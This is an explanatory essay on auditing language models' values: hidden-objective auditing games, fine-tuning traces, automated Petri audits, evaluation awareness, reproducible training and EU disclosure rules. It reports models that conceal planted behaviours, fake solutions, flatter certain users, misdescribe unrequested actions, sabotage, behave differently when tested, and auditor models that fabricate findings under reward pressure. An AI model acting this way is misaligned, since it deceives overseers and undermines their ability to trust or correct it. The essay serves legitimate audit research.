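| Summaries from an automated audit | 30.9% |
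| A steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools all disrupt the usual conversation format. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. Agents used these tools poorly on their own, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never tried it. The tools became useful when a second model generated many different prompts and returned all the results.

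User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation, was particularly good at exposing a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories, and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession. None of the tools that read activations helped the agent find this behaviour.

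Those tools helped mainly with the easiest targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three or four points on models with the stronger training. Agents sometimes didn't understand the evidence they had. For example, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input formats of competitive programming problems in the model that faked its solutions, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. The honesty vector did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have.

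Chat alone was enough to find the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs. The concern is obvious when a model refuses to explain how to kill a rat. The college's assistant, as first downloaded, has the opposite tendency, which would probably be harder to detect because an auditor would have to notice what a competent answer leaves out.

Prefilling an answer or removing the chat format doesn't require reading the model's activations, but a commercial API may not let users do either. Anyone who runs the weights can do both, so some of the advantage of open weights in an audit comes from control over the conversation.

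### Traces of fine-tuning

An auditor who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can compare the two. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At a middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before).

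The result is a steering vector that the editor made unintentionally. An auditor can read it by having the model translate it into words, or by adding it to the fine-tuned model, which exaggerates whatever the model learned. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke with a method for baking cakes.

An agent based on GPT-5 used these readings to try to identify what 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. With five questions to the models, it identified the broad subject or purpose for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Both did worse on the details, where the first agent scored at least four out of five for 30% of the models and the chat-only agent for 1%.

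So if the college passed its adapter to another college, the recipient could probably discover that it concerned poultry and welfare. A slight preference for one brand of feed would be easier to miss. The recipient wouldn't need the exact starting model. In tests on five sets of false facts, the method worked about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned assistant with the base model, although the two also differed by all of the assistant's other training.

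Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training document is about baking, so the model can reduce its error by favouring baking whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the base model's. The fine-tuned models then predicted the baking documents and similar material less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

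The traces fade when the training data is less uniform. Adding one ordinary web page for every ten training documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than two out of five. Mixing also weakened the planted belief in the smallest Llama model, but the belief mostly survived in the other models. The college should mix its data this way anyway, to stop its assistant from bringing up animals everywhere, and doing so would also make the edit harder for an outsider to detect.

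### What each kind of access adds

Conversation can reveal any value that shows in ordinary answers, and it is the only kind of access that lets an auditor directly measure how strong a value is. Weights also let the auditor control the format and see the activations, which helps most when the edit was narrow and the auditor has an earlier version. Training data helped greatly in the hidden-objective game. *AuditBench* had no tool for searching the training data, so it can't show whether data would have beaten the best conversational methods.

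Allbery predicted that people would build tools, quite possibly with machine learning, to look for tampering in training sets too large to read. Anthropic's agents did this on a small scale. But data that looks harmless can still pass on a trait, as subliminal learning shows, and methods that trace a behaviour back to training examples work poorly when thousands of examples contributed to it.

The developer's other files help in more limited ways. An auditor can test the model against a specification, find an inherited bias in a reward model's ranking of words, and use persona vectors to measure a trait they already suspect.

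Planted behaviours may be a poor guide to real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour added by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that emerges diffusely. Minder and colleagues' results support this, since ordinary chat training left few traces or none. Nobody fine-tuned the college's assistant to neglect animals, and there is no earlier assistant that considered them, so an auditor could not isolate the neglect by subtracting an earlier model from the current one.

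The planted behaviours are in one way harder to find than many real ones, because the researchers trained the models to conceal them. OpenAI's models did not conceal their references to goblins, and users noticed them. An auditing game also has a single right answer, so if an investigator finds a real fault that Llama already had, it counts as a miss. These experiments are better for comparing tools than for estimating how much an audit of a commercial model would find.

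### Automated audits

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the kind of audit that developers run before a release. The user supplies a short description of a scenario. An auditor model then simulates everything the target model interacts with, including users and tools, over many turns. A judge model scores the transcript for faults such as deception and sycophancy.

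Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares recent models on 181 scenarios. Two auditor models ran each scenario and three judges scored each transcript, which gave 1,086 scores for each model tested. Grok 4 would take an action nobody had asked for, then misdescribe it when questioned. A questionnaire would probably have missed this pattern. The scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many scenarios give a model the chance to misbehave. An auditor can say that one model deceives users more often than another on these scenarios, but not how often it deceives them in general.

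Petri's standard scenarios concentrate on serious misconduct such as sabotage, so an auditor interested in farming advice would have to write scenarios about farms. When *AuditBench* gave its investigator summaries of Petri transcripts, the investigator found the concern for animals in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60 with chat alone. It spent less time on its own questions and pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. However, it caught models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 runs, up from 17.

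The current version, Petri 3.0, separates the auditor from the target so that users can adapt each one. It also works with Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as independent of any AI company.

Automated auditors can also accuse models falsely. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models whose system prompts contained a hidden behaviour. It learned to manufacture alarming findings when rewarded for transcripts that looked alarming, and to announce conclusions it hadn't established when rewarded for correct answers. Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and when half of the training used harmless models. The best auditor slightly outscored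 the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on audit quality (72.7 against 68.0) and rarely raised false alarms. It tended to vary one thing at a time and compare the target's answers instead of pressing for a confession.

An audit is more convincing if the auditor also examined models without the fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of this kind, in which a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. But these saboteurs weren't trained in concealment, and Rosu and Wang say that the auditing systems developers use largely fail against the *AuditBench* models that were.

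### When the model knows it is being tested

These audits all depend on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes pre-release tests less reliable. An assistant that recognises an ethics test might mention the hens to the auditor but not to the farmer.

Petri's developers tried to make their scenarios less obviously tests by rewriting the descriptions to include more background and adding a classifier that sends the auditor's message back for rewriting if it looks implausible. On Claude models, the changes together reduced the rate at which models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. A rate of 40%, for example, would fall to about 21%. Some models also took fewer unrequested actions afterwards, but this may not mean they behaved better, because the opportunities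 to misbehave now came later, among routine material, and the models sometimes failed to notice them.

Some clues that an AI is being tested can't be removed without spoiling the test. For example, a scenario about an AI that discovers fraud has to contain some fraud. Most of what an auditor would want to ask about farming doesn't have this problem, because students already send requests such as a plan to house 5,000 hens. In this respect, ordinary values are easier to audit than a willingness to commit sabotage.

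Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the audit inside real coding-agent software, with the system prompt and tools the model would have in real use. Anthropic measures realism by showing a judge model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and counting how often the judge mistakes the audit for the real one. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would be wrong half the time. The measure needs real transcripts, which outside auditors rarely have.

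Counting how often a model mentions a test is less reliable, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol said it was being evaluated in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. These figures can't show whether the newer model recognised tests less often or mentioned them less often.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models acting as agents responded to warnings and restrictions. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was widest in the models that most often misjudged what the test was for. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its score substantially in one direction, and telling it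 a wrong purpose shifted it in the other.

An assistant asked about battery cages might likewise think the question tests its practical knowledge, or whether it lectures farmers, and answer accordingly. The auditor should ask for the same advice in several ways that suggest different purposes. If the assistant's concern for animals varies with the apparent purpose, that is evidence of how stable the value is.

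### Auditors inside the company

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. Outsiders can run their own versions of the tests and audits, but only the developer can monitor its training runs and customers' conversations. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company.

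Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. The agreement doesn't mention weights or training data. Transluce can ask for more access and will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

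OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information before the report appears. Transluce can't publish results about internal models, and it takes no payment for the work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six people will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert human control.

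With access to training transcripts, an auditor could answer questions that can't be answered by chatting with the model. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing answers from training with the rewards they received, and an embedded auditor might be able to do something similar. The public would still have to trust the auditor's account, because nobody outside the company could repeat the work.

### Rebuilding a program to check it

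Suppose a developer publishes its training data, which contains no advertising, and someone at the company then adds a few thousand documents praising one brand of feed before training begins. An auditor couldn't discover this by reading the published data, because the model was trained on a different dataset.

Free-software developers have the same worry about compiled programs, because an intruder who tampers with the computer that compiles them can corrupt the result even if the source code is clean. This is why projects such as Debian, Tails and NixOS work on reproducible builds. If several independent people compile the same source with the same tools and their results match the published program byte for byte, they have good evidence that nobody tampered with it during compilation.

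An auditor who reruns training may not get the same weights, partly because of rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If it kept three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of units and don't always combine the results in the same order. A tiny difference early in training can then lead to different final weights.

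A 2022 study that Hatta cites exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one. Researchers have since made language models give identical answers to identical prompts by fixing the order in which the chip adds numbers. The first version reduced the number of answers a chip could produce in a given time by about 61.5%, and a later one cut the overhead to about 34%. Developers have extended the method to reinforcement learning.

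The other obstacles are cost and secrecy. Repeating Olmo 3's full training to check it would cost another $2.75 million, and an outside auditor can't repeat the training of a model whose data is secret. The "data information" that the Open Source Initiative accepts wouldn't be enough, because rebuilding a model exactly requires the exact data.

### The case for demanding reproducibility

Hatta nevertheless argues that reproducibility should do for AI what the GPL did for software. Nobody can audit a trillion weights by reading them, so Hatta thinks auditors can only check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed model. Developers would have to make training repeatable, specify the software and hardware, and list every input, including the exact training text. Independent bodies would then retrain the models, or at least rerun them, and publish fingerprints of the results. Hatta wants these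 requirements for future self-improving systems used in government, defence and safety-critical medicine, which would also have to keep a signed log of every change they made to themselves.

Hatta acknowledges the objection that only the largest companies could afford to comply, and proposes starting with small, specialised models, increasing the demands as the tools improve, and leaving the checking to a neutral consortium. This might work for a model the size of the college's, but at 2026 prices even Hatta doesn't think it meaningful to require most developers to fully reproduce the largest systems.

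A more basic difficulty is that a perfect rebuild does not show what the model values. The charity could retrain the assistant, match every byte, and still not know how it advises people on hens. Hatta is also too pessimistic about other kinds of audit, since conversation alone was enough to reveal the planted concern for animals in nearly every run. Reproducibility would serve the narrower purpose of showing that the published data is the right place to look for a planted advertisement, which is what Allbery's argument requires.

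Hatta would allow a small numerical tolerance where exact repetition isn't feasible. Even a small tolerance could be risky for values, because about 5 million tokens of documents were enough to change a model's advice on animals. An auditor would have to show that the permitted difference is too small to hide an edit of that size.

### Spot checks, signatures and attestation

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check training without repeating all of it. The developer keeps a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and a series of checkpoints. A verifier chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for those, and checks whether each result is close enough to the next checkpoint. The verifier can also test how well a checkpoint predicts the text it was supposedly trained on last. Models predict text unusually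 well just after training on it, so if the checkpoint doesn't, the transcript is probably false. The developer could show the verifier, in confidence, data that it can't publish.

Megha Srivastava and colleagues dealt with the rounding problem in 2024. In their method, the developer trains at higher precision and records which way close cases were rounded, so an auditor with a different chip can round them the same way. They reproduced training exactly on three types of chip, with models of up to 117 million weights.

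Spot checks are good at catching large frauds and poor at catching small edits. Suppose a transcript covers 550 billion tokens in 10,000 intervals of 55 million each, and the verifier checks 100 at random. If the developer falsified 5% of the intervals, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

But 5 million tokens about animals, or about feed, would fit inside a single interval, which the verifier has only a 1% chance of picking. The verifier would do better to concentrate on the end of training. A fine-tuning set of 4 billion tokens would fill about 73 such intervals, and repeating all of them for a 7-billion-weight model would cost around $300, by the estimate in the section on training data. Bhatia and colleagues found that most of the change in a model's values during post-training happened in the fine-tuning stage, so this partial check would be valuable despite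 its low price.

Signed records cost almost nothing to make. The developer calculates a fingerprint of each file of data or code, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, then dates it and signs it with a private key. In a later dispute, an auditor who obtains the file can confirm that it is the one the developer recorded. This stops a developer from secretly altering its training data after a scandal. The record doesn't prove that the developer trained on that file, or that it used no other data.

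Attestation covers the running system. A secure part of the chip takes a fingerprint of the weights and software that a server has loaded, and signs it with a key that the server's operator can't copy. A customer can then check that the model answering them is the one an auditor examined. The customer has to trust the chip's maker, and the check covers only what the fingerprint includes. When retired instructions reached Grok through a separate code path in July 2025, a signature on the published prompt file would still have been valid. Only a fingerprint of the whole text sent to the model, or of all the software that assembled it, could have exposed the difference.

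### What the law makes developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the main public disclosure duty. It requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and the Act gave developers until August 2027 for models already on the market. The duty also covers openly released models, although the Act exempts many of them from other paperwork.

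Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, a developer discloses the general types and amounts of data it used and names the large public datasets. For text collected from the web, it lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer. The developer also has to say whether it used customers' data or text generated by other models. The template's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others protect their rights.

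An auditor couldn't audit a model's values from such a summary. It might show that a developer had collected text from a poultry trade magazine, but not which articles, how often the model was trained on them, or what they said about suffering. It also wouldn't include the examples of good answers, the judgements about which answers were better, or the rewards. A statement that another company's model generated some of the data would be a useful lead, since the choice of that model can affect the result.

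The EU AI Act comes closer to addressing a model's values in the technical documentation that developers must keep for regulators. This must cover the main design choices and what the model "is designed to optimise for". The EU's AI Office can request it, but the public, the college and the charity can't. From January 2026, a 2024 California law requires developers to post a summary of their training datasets but, like the Act, it requires only descriptions, not the data.

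The EU's rules probably wouldn't require the college itself to disclose anything. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The college could change its assistant's advice on animals with a few dollars' worth of training and pass the weights on without having to publish the documents it had used.
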